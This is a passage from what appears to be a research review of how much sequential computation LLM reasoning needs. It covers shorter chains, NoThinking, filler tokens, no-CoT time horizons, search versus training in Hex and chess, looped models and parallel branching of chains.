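Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, did not use forcing. They had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times and compared the shortest, the longest and a random chain for the same question. The table gives average accuracy and chain length on three sets of competition mathematics problems, excluding chains that hadn't finished within 32,768 tokens.

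| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083 tokens) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

R1 would not necessarily do better if it were made to write less. A chain is often long because the model took a wrong turn and had to go back, so the length may be a result of the model's difficulty rather than its cause. Muennighoff and colleagues noticed the same thing when they kept sampling until every chain fit under a limit. Tighter limits gave higher accuracy, and on one question they inspected, the short chain went straight to the right approach while the longer one backtracked a lot. But chains this short were rare,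 and getting them under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 tries per sample.

Hassid and colleagues based a method on this pattern. Their system starts several chains at once, stops them all when the first one or the first three have finished, and votes if there are three. For the Nemotron model, taking the first chain to finish matched a majority vote with up to 40% fewer tokens. However, this still takes many more tokens than running a single chain. Running 20 copies of DeepSeek-R1-0528 until the first one finishes takes roughly 20 × 12,750 = 255,000 tokens, compared with 379,000 for a full vote and 19,000 for a single chain.

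These results give some support to the claim about compute, because the same model often reached the right answer with a chain two thirds its usual length or shorter. But the shortest chains still ran to thousands of tokens, and the researchers found that harder questions took longer chains. Their method still relies on a long chain, and uses parallel runs to find a good one.

### Short attempts with and without a checker

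Ma and colleagues made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B skip most of its reasoning, a method they call NoThinking. The model normally reasons at length in a separate section before writing out a solution. They filled in that section themselves with a statement that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to the solution. It still wrote out the solution step by step, so NoThinking shortens the chain of thought without removing it.

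With no limit on length, NoThinking used two to five times fewer tokens than normal reasoning. On most benchmarks it did worse with one attempt but caught up as the number of attempts grew. With a limit of about 700 tokens, it solved 51.3% of a set of problems from AMC 2023, an easier competition than AIME, while normal reasoning solved 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning did better with one attempt, but NoThinking did better with two or more.

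These limits are very tight for a model whose natural chains averaged 11,218 tokens in Hassid and colleagues' experiments. Normal reasoning must often have run out of tokens before reaching a solution, so part of NoThinking's advantage comes from the same cut-off effect that hurt Sharma and Chopra's parallel chains.

Having a checker to identify right answers also made a big difference. On AIME 2025 with 3,500 tokens per attempt, repeated NoThinking attempts included a right answer for 53.7% of the problems, compared with 40.0% for normal reasoning. After a majority vote, the scores were 33.3% and 30.0%, a difference of one problem. The short attempts produced a better set of candidate answers, but most of that advantage disappeared with voting.

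Mathematicians can check proofs perfectly by writing them in Lean, a formal language whose software accepts a proof only if every step is valid. On two collections of Lean problems, parallel NoThinking matched the accuracy of normal reasoning with a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the waiting time. This is probably the best evidence among these experiments that parallel short chains can need less computation, since nobody had cut the normal chains short. However, the result covers only one model in early 2025, and Ma and colleagues don't know why these two collections suit NoThinking so well.

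Even without a checker, the parallel short attempts slightly beat full-length reasoning on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, by 55.8% to 54.1%. They did worse at programming. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so the researchers couldn't choose one by vote and instead picked the program in which the model was most confident.

### Harder problems and stronger models

Researchers were comparing these ways of using tokens before reasoning models existed. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best method for each level. Matching the method to the difficulty did as well as simple repeated sampling while using about a quarter of the computation.

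Revising one answer repeatedly tended to work better on easy questions, while separate attempts or a search guided by a scoring model tended to work better on hard ones. At first sight, this is the opposite of what the necessity claim predicts. Snell and colleagues suggest that a first attempt at an easy question is usually on the right track and needs only some correction, while a hard question may need an entirely different approach. Neither method helped much on the hardest questions.

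The model in that experiment could revise its answers only because the researchers had trained it specifically to do that. Reasoning models can drop an approach partway through a chain, so the distinction between revising and starting over applies less well to them.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. They used 456 hard programming problems and a much stronger model, trained from ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. The model wrote a program and judged it eight times. In the sequential version, the run stopped if all eight verdicts were positive. Otherwise the model received one of the negative verdicts and tried to fix the program, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, the model wrote up to 16 separate programs and submitted the one with the most positive verdicts.

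| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel | 160,000 | 45% |
| Sequential | 160,000 | 49% |
| Sequential, at its plateau | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 sequential runs in parallel | 7,600,000 | 61% |

The sequential version was ahead at every budget tested, even though the problems were hard. Unlike plain repeated attempts, it received specific criticism after each failure. Once it stopped improving, running 16 copies in parallel added six points, at about 15 times the cost.

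Much of the sequential advantage seems to come from the model's weakness at checking which independent attempts are correct. In a separate test with an earlier version of the model, eight independent programs included a correct one for about 54% of the problems, but selecting by the model's own verdicts yielded a correct one for only 48%. Eight programs at 60,000 tokens each use 480,000 tokens, so with a perfect checker, independent attempts would have roughly matched the sequential plateau using a similar number of tokens. But each attempt was itself a chain of about 60,000 tokens, so these results don't show that short chains would have been enough.

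Yang and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches in mathematics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 problems with one attempt, 48 when it criticised and revised its answer once, and 52 when it wrote three answers and picked one. The three answers cost more, and the gain per extra dollar was about the same for both methods. On tasks that involved operating a set of apps, repeated self-review lowered the number Flash completed from 78 to 55 out of 160. More sequential steps don't help if the model criticises its own work poorly.

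Difficulty also matters because repeated sampling takes a great deal of computation on problems that a model rarely solves. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* argues that extra computation on these problems has to go into individual answers. This is a good argument against blind sampling under realistic compute budgets, but better training could raise the chance of success per attempt without making the answers longer.

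### Untrained models that catch up

Reinforcement learning raises a model's odds of solving a problem in one attempt, and one influential experiment suggests that it may do little else. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. With one attempt, the trained models did better, sometimes by nearly 30 points. But the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

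Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a mathematics problem counts as solved if the final number is right. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved. For 24 of 25 questions, at least one answer had valid reasoning. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed a similar pattern.

They conclude that the training made good chains more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 50%, the base model can reach the same 50% with about 34 attempts and a checker that recognizes a right answer. Without a checker, the base model's rare right answers would usually lose a majority vote among its attempts.

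This result supports part of the claim about compute, since the training seems to reduce the need for dozens of attempts. It shows very little about depth, because the experiment compares many long chains with fewer long chains. Both models could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME questions also tended to be long, and they included the model checking and reconsidering its own work.

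Two replies from 2026 dispute how general the finding is. Zhang and colleagues gave their programming model up to 256 attempts per problem at different stages of training. Before reinforcement learning on writing programs, it solved 57% to 59% of the problems, and afterwards about 73%. The trained version also solved more problems at every equal token budget, whereas Yue and colleagues had matched only the number of attempts. The starting point was different too, because this model had already been trained on several thousand worked solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that programming offers more room to discover new strategies than mathematics does.

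*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to help the model retain the new reasoning. But Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns, so much of the gain may come from the teacher. Together, the replies suggest that the early training methods were limited, not that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can solve.

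### Tokens, money and waiting time

When one long chain and several short ones use the same total number of tokens, the long chain still uses somewhat more computation, because its later tokens attend to a longer text. One chain of 24,576 tokens involves about 300 million pairs of tokens, while six chains of 4,096 involve about 50 million in total. Attention is only part of the computation, so the overall difference is less than sixfold.

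The case for parallel runs is much stronger when waiting time matters. Six chains run side by side can finish in about the time of one, while six sequential steps take six times as long unless parts of the work can also run in parallel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a version of s1 on 500 competition mathematics problems. Longer chains made better use of each token, but a vote among parallel chains of fixed length could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Someone with many idle processors might therefore sensibly choose parallel chains, while someone paying by the token might choose longer ones.

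The ranking changes again when cost is measured in money, because token prices differ between models. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, Flash solved 50 of 60 problems with a vote among three answers, at $0.144 per problem, and 52 when it judged its own three answers, at $0.176. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model with much higher prices per token, solved 57 in a single attempt for $0.103. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, which are about half those used above, the two Flash methods cost $0.072 and $0.088, which makes them cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

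## Replacing the written chain with one pass, a larger model or repeated layers

Comparisons at equal compute keep the model fixed and rearrange its tokens. Researchers can also remove the written chain and test whether something else can produce the answer. If a stronger model immediately answers a question on which a weaker one used 1,500 tokens, the question did not require those tokens, and the cost claim holds for that question.

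A wider or better-trained network that replaces the written chain avoids a long sequential computation. A network that runs the same layers hundreds of times before answering also produces no written steps, but it may take as many dependent steps as a long chain.

### What models can answer without writing anything

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and judgements relevant to AI safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning (a chain of thought, or CoT) before they answered.

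The researchers measured each question's difficulty by the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper, and by the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, needs. For the token count, they ran o3-mini eight times on each question and took the shortest chain that ended in a right answer. They then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against difficulty. They call the difficulty at which the curve crosses 50% the model's horizon.

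GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. This means it correctly answers about half the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, without writing any reasoning tokens itself. The horizon in minutes has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days), and the horizon in tokens has doubled every 437 days. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of a single pass has grown only slowly in recent years, so most of this improvement probably comes from models doing more with the layers they have. This is good evidence for the cost claim on questions of this size.

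Models allowed to reason in writing have improved faster. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier reported that the length of software task such models could handle doubled every 182 days. At those rates, task length grows fourfold in a year with written reasoning and twofold without it. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4, because most of the later gains came from written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but there's no sign that models limited to a single pass are catching up.

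At the current pace, the horizon would take about three years to grow from 1,500 tokens to 8,793, the average length of R1's chains on competition problems. By then, reasoning models will presumably be using their chains to solve harder problems.

"Three minutes of reasoning" is also a generous description, because some of the benchmarks include questions of factual recall, and a model may remember something that a person would have to work out. Many of the human times are estimates. The researchers had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured times.

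The token measure avoids using human times but depends on how wordy o3-mini is. o3-mini must have used some of its 1,500 tokens for planning and checking, so GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily perform 1,500 tokens' worth of dependent steps in one pass. The measure also leaves out every question that o3-mini failed eight times, although models without a chain rarely solved those. However, the test may underestimate reasoning models, because they have little practice at answering immediately.

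### Filler tokens as a test of width

GPT-5.5 and GPT-2 differ in size, training and knowledge, so comparing their horizons can't show which of these caused the gap. Filler tokens allow a cleaner test because they let the same model do more computation and change nothing else.

Suppose a model with 100 layers reads a question followed by 100 dots. The dots let it do much more computation in parallel, because it runs its layers at 100 extra positions. But each layer can read only the output of lower layers at earlier positions, so information still passes through at most 100 layers on its way to the answer. If the model wrote 100 tokens of its own instead, the longest path would be about 10,000 layers, because each token can carry a result back to the first layer. The dots can't carry results because they are the same whatever the model has worked out.

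The first results were negative. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's chains of thought with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain it had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks, and fell slightly on some. The written chains had raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra word problems, the task where they helped most.

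A year later, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can, in principle, use filler. A four-layer model was trained to decide whether a list contains three entries that add up to zero. Each entry is a short row of digits, and only the last digit of each sum counts. The model was always right when given dots as filler but failed without them. It can use each dot to add one pair of entries, and the next layer can then look for a third entry that brings the total to zero.

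But the model learned to use the dots only from worked examples in which the pair sums didn't depend on one another. It didn't learn to use them from examples in which later steps used earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens still can't solve problems outside TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

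#### Newer models do gain from filler

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt found that recent models benefit from filler without special training. Adding tokens that count upward, or repeating the problem, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. In later tests, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts together.

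In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) extended the test to 13 models. The filler for every question was the numbers from 1 to 100. The two tasks were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
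|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

In the last two rows, GPT-5.5 did 77 points better than GPT-5.2 on arithmetic with no filler, a far larger gain than filler gave any model. If the setting that turns reasoning off worked as intended, a better model replaced written steps that the extra width from filler could not. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, since they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. They also couldn't insert the filler themselves into the GPT models' answers, which may have caused selection effects.

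Some of the gain may not come from extra computation about the question. In Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, some of the benefit on multiplication remained when the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading the question. The kind of filler also mattered, and sequences that helped with no worked examples in the prompt often hurt when there were ten. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice knowledge and science questions, mostly for smaller models, but it also reports that one kind of filler, the padding token, badly hurt most models once there were more than 64 of them.

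#### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks was a small system of equations, such as ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, with the question "what is 3da − 79?" The real prompts also contained other equations. The solver has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in order, each from the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

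The researchers translated the models' internal states at each layer into the tokens they most resembled. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across many positions. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. The computation with filler therefore looked more like one ordinary pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. Brauer and colleagues base this on average patterns for a single task and don't claim to have identified two separate algorithms.

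They also copied the internal states at the filler positions from one problem into another. This made the first problem's answer much more likely, so the models do use what they compute there. One task required adding two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were typically present at the filler positions but their sum was missing. The model had retrieved the numbers in parallel but failed at the addition, which depended on both.

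These experiments show that a model can carry out four or five dependent steps in one pass, and that width can make the pass more reliable. They provide much less evidence about longer series. Baherwani and colleagues note that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems, as one would expect if depth matters. But developers have trained models on written chains for years and hardly at all on filler, so part of the difference may come from training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on prompts with filler, the model got better at the tasks but gained no lasting advantage from the filler.

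### Trading training for search in Hex

Board games provide the best measurements of how far training can replace computation at the time of answering. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, combine a neural network with a tree search. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search follows those moves to future positions and runs the network on each new one. Each position is called a node, so a one-node search runs the network only once, on the current position.

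In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones tested trained networks with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to a single node. At that rate, a network with 100 times the training can replace a search of about 225 nodes with a single evaluation of the board.

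Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. Jones thinks this is probably because a search has to improve the move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Training more in order to search less therefore makes sense for someone who will face similar positions many times, but not for a problem that comes up once.

Training also becomes a poorer substitute for search as play approaches perfection. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) and measured strength in Elo points, with perfect play at zero. Larger networks alone reached only about −500, which corresponds to taking roughly 5% of the points against a perfect opponent. Improving beyond that required more search. Ten times the training cut the search needed for weak play by a factor of about 40, but for strong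 play, 40 times the training cut it by a factor of only about 13. At perfect play, more training could not replace any search.

That pattern fits the claim that hard problems need long step-by-step computation, but doesn't prove it. Jones's networks had at most eight layers, and a deeper or better-designed one might have come closer to perfect play in a single pass. The number of nodes also measures total work, and although a 512-node search chooses many of its nodes based on earlier ones, it isn't a single chain of 512 dependent steps.

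The Hex rate gives a rough idea of how much more training a language model would need to replace its chain. Fitting a chain of 10,000 tokens into a single token would cut the compute per answer 10,000-fold. At 10 times the training for every 15-fold cut, that would take about 2,500 times the training, but nobody has shown that the rate holds over such a range. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that for most tasks, developers could cut the compute per answer by at least a factor of ten with 10 to 100 times the training, and that combining techniques might cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

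### Chess networks that play without search

Chess is a harder test, because strong play seems to depend on calculating many moves ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time. Stockfish had evaluated 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, searching for a twentieth of a second on each. The transformer learned to predict these evaluations without searching. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

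The researchers compared it with its teacher and with two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source recreation of AlphaZero), which they ran with and without search. The table shows ratings from a tournament among the programs. Where it has two ratings without search, the first is for the network choosing its move directly, and the second is for the network comparing the positions after each legal move.

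| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 / 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 / 2418 | 2858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, its teacher | – | 2711 |

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is very strong by human standards. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. Some people call such networks grandmasters, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word because nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments.

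The transformer is still much weaker than Stockfish, its teacher. Under the standard rating formula, the 412-point difference means it would take about 9% of the points in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect imitation was out of reach and that new architectures might help more than larger models.

*Chessformer* (2026) describes a Leela network with a new architecture, built around the way chess pieces move, that reached a rating of 2374 with a single pass per move. The 270-million-parameter transformer was rated 2299 in the same comparison and used 56 times as much computation. Some of the 2024 gap between search and no search was therefore due to poor network design, which supports the claim about the amount of computation. With search, though, the same network played much better and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

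#### Deep tactics in one pass

Forced checkmates show more directly how much look-ahead one pass can replace. A mate in four takes seven moves, four by one side and three by the other, so with about 30 legal moves per turn there are some 22 billion possible sequences. Miłosz and colleagues started from a Leela network that solved 77% of such puzzles without search. The network has 15 layers, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It isn't checking billions of lines, so it must have learned patterns that make checking most of them unnecessary.

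About two thousand steps of reinforcement learning raised the figure to 81% with no loss of playing strength. The newly solved puzzles had been near misses. In 71% of the original failures, the network had already ranked the right move second, and training moved some of these to first place. It recovered none of the solutions to which the network had given a probability below about 5%. A version trained on puzzles alone made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in actual games. More training could therefore improve the ranking of moves the network already rated as fairly likely, but it didn't supply lines of play that the network had missed.

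A network can learn to do without search only after the search has been done. Stockfish's evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine, and the 270-million-parameter transformer learned from them over ten million sequential updates. Leela's networks learned from games in which the program had examined 600 nodes per move. This works in chess because the rules never change and an engine can label as many positions as needed, but no existing engine can supply the answer to an open mathematical problem.

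### Distillation and bigger language models

Developers do something similar with language models through distillation, in which a smaller or faster model learns from another model's output. If the student learns to copy long chains, as the R1-Distill models did, it uses less compute per token but works just as sequentially. A student that learns to reach the same answers with less writing is more relevant to the claim about how much computation hard problems need.

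In an early attempt in 2024, described by Baherwani and colleagues, Yuntian Deng and colleagues gradually removed the written steps during training until the model had to answer grade-school word problems from GSM8K with no visible reasoning. It still got more than half of them right. But these problems are short, and the small reasoning model that Ghosal and colleagues tested scored 82% on them with a written chain.

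More cautious versions shorten the chain but keep it. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reports that models trained on shortened solutions, with more shortening for easier problems, wrote chains up to 30% shorter with no loss of accuracy. This reduced overhead, but at least 70% of the chain's length remained. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Models below a certain size probably also can't become capable general agents, however good their teacher.

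A bigger model can save tokens too. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped published models by training computation. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the best models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) The figure of 14 is close to Jones's 15 for Hex, but this is partly luck, because the two groups differed in more than the amount of training and each token takes more computation to produce in a larger model.

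A larger model becomes a worse substitute for a long chain as problems get harder. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about nine times as much training computation as gpt-oss-20b, which was released the same day. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model would have gained less from extra tokens on SciCode if size simply replaced reasoning, so training and long chains work together on hard problems. Scores also levelled off at some number of tokens for every amount of training, so a weak model can't always make up for less training by writing more.

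This evidence supports the claim that a written chain can be replaced for questions that take a person a few minutes, and for kinds of problem that come up often enough to train on. There is much less evidence that it can be replaced for the hardest problems, and the strongest systems in both chess and mathematics still do a lot of computation after seeing the question.

### Looped and recursive networks

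Some designs compute in sequential steps without writing them out as text. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. Running a 20-layer block 50 times gives a path of 1,000 layers, as deep as that of a 100-layer model writing ten tokens. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped language model in 2025. Another design, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input instead of having the model write a token and read it.

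Liu and colleagues group repeated layers with chains of thought, because both let the number of sequential steps grow with the problem. In terms of opaque serial depth, a looped model only moves the steps to where nobody can read them. Its success would show that reasoning needn't be in words, but wouldn't support the claim that it needn't be sequential. The same applies to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), which describes replacing the written chain with a shorter series of invented tokens. If the model writes those tokens one after another, each can still depend on the ones before.

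The clearest example of repeated layers replacing a written chain is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025. It has two layers and only a few million parameters, which makes it thousands of times smaller than a language model. It starts with a guess at the solution and improves it by applying those layers hundreds of times, so its computation is very deep even though it writes no chain. It solved most of a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles, the kind that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate sequential reasoning.

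This supports the necessity claim, but not decisively. A looped network has few weights to learn for its depth, which helps a lot when training examples are scarce. A very wide network trained on many more examples might solve the same puzzles in one pass. Separating the two explanations would require training looped and unlooped networks with the same total computation and enough data for both.

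Looping could still make many of the tokens in a chain unnecessary. A written token carries very little information to the next pass, while a looped model carries over its whole internal state of thousands of numbers. A looped model might therefore need far fewer passes when the chain is long because each token holds so little, as in counting the ones in a list. It would need just as many passes when each step depends on the result of the one before.

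## How much of a reasoning chain could run side by side

A model writes its chain one token at a time, but a later step doesn't always depend on the earlier ones. If a chain works out the areas of two triangles and then adds them, the second area doesn't depend on the first, so two copies of the model could have worked out the two areas at the same time.

Several research groups have tried to find out how much of a real reasoning chain could run side by side. They mark which parts depend on which, rewrite the independent parts as branches that split off and rejoin, and train a model to write that way. Then they measure the longest run of tokens that must still be generated one after another.

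### Turning a chain into branches

*Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite 1,000 reasoning chains in five stages. Gemini split each chain into steps with short summaries, identified neighbouring steps that didn't depend on each other, and arranged those as parallel branches. It then copied the original text back in and added a plan before each group of branches and a conclusion after it. Finally, it removed words like "similarly" and any mention of another branch's contents.

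One of the chains counts the fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, whose numerator and denominator multiply to 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The model worked out how many times 20! can be divided by each prime number. For 2 the count is 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18, and for 3 it is 6 + 2 = 8. Neither sum uses the other, so each prime gets its own branch.

The question doesn't require any of these counts. In lowest terms, all the factors of 2 must be in either the numerator or the denominator, and the same is true of every other prime. There are eight primes up to 20, which gives 2⁸ = 256 fractions, and half of them are below 1. The rewriting therefore parallelized work that a better solution would have skipped.

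In *Adaptive parallel reasoning*, an overview of these methods, Xie and Lian (2026) measure the serial depth of a branched chain as the number of tokens on its longest path. Suppose a chain of 6,000 tokens has 2,000 that must come in order, plus two groups of branches, each with branches of 1,000, 600 and 400 tokens. The longest path includes the 2,000 ordered tokens and the 1,000-token branch from each group, for a total of 4,000. The whole chain is therefore 1.5 times as long as its longest path.

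More than 98% of the chains that Yang and colleagues examined contained steps that could run in parallel, with about seven groups of branches per chain. But when the researchers described a format for writing parallel branches to DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them to use it, the models wrote far fewer branches than their ordinary chains implicitly contained.

### Subtasks and trials

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why steps can run in parallel. Subtasks are parts of one solution, and the answer needs all of them, like the areas of the two triangles. Trials are alternative attempts, and one success may be enough. Running subtasks side by side loses nothing if they are independent, but running trials that way removes the chance to learn from one failure before making the next attempt.

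Their main example is the puzzle of making 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10, using each number once. DeepSeek-R1 tried 10 × (9 − 6) − 9, which is 21, then 9 × (10 − 6) − 9, which is 27, and then (9 + 9) × (10 − 6), which is 72. After more failures it found that 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24, then looked for a simpler solution but didn't find one.

The rewritten version has three subtasks: use 6 as a multiplier (four trials), try dividing 9 × 10 (one trial), and look for simpler alternatives (three trials). With eight processors, all eight trials would take only as long as the longest one.

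This puzzle suits parallel search very well. There are at most 7,680 ways to write an expression with four numbers (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), and each takes three operations to evaluate. A machine with enough parallel processors could try them all at once.

However, the example also shows how loose the labels are. By the paper's definition, every subtask is necessary for the answer, yet the second one alone produces 24. The rewriting also benefits from hindsight. R1 multiplied 9 by 10 and tried dividing the result by 4 before it tried dividing by 6, whereas the rewritten plan includes division using 9 × 10 and the remaining 6 and 9 from the start. We can't tell from the chain whether R1 would have found the solution without the earlier attempt.

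Zhang and colleagues then estimated how common trials are in the chains of nine models. They used the first 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam and the first 100 from OpenMath, a collection of math problems. A prompted language model labelled each step as a subtask or a trial. The table gives the share of trials for six of the nine models.

| Model | OpenMath | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
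| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 76.1% |

These percentages are shares of the parallelizable steps, not of the whole chain. For example, if 40% of DeepSeek-V4's steps on Humanity's Last Exam were parallelizable, trials would make up only 26% of all its steps. The paper's appendix describes two labels, subtask and trial, and mentions none for a step that has to wait for another. The percentages therefore can't show how much of a chain is serial.

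The figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT are even less reliable, because their developers hide the full chains. Zhang and colleagues had to label steps in summaries, which may leave out failed attempts or merge several into one.

All nine models had a higher share of trials on Humanity's Last Exam, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that harder problems involve more trial and error. That's plausible, but the exam also covers many subjects besides mathematics, which could explain some of the difference.

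Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite balance for R1. About 79% of the branches in their data were of the kind that all contribute to the answer, and only about a fifth explored alternatives. They used different problems and counted branches instead of steps. Parason's steps were also labelled on the instruction that text starting with "Alternatively", "Wait" or "But" probably begins a new subproblem, which may split a search into many small steps and so raise the count of trials. R1 probably does a lot of searching, but these counts don't establish what share of its work that is.

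### How much shorter the longest path becomes

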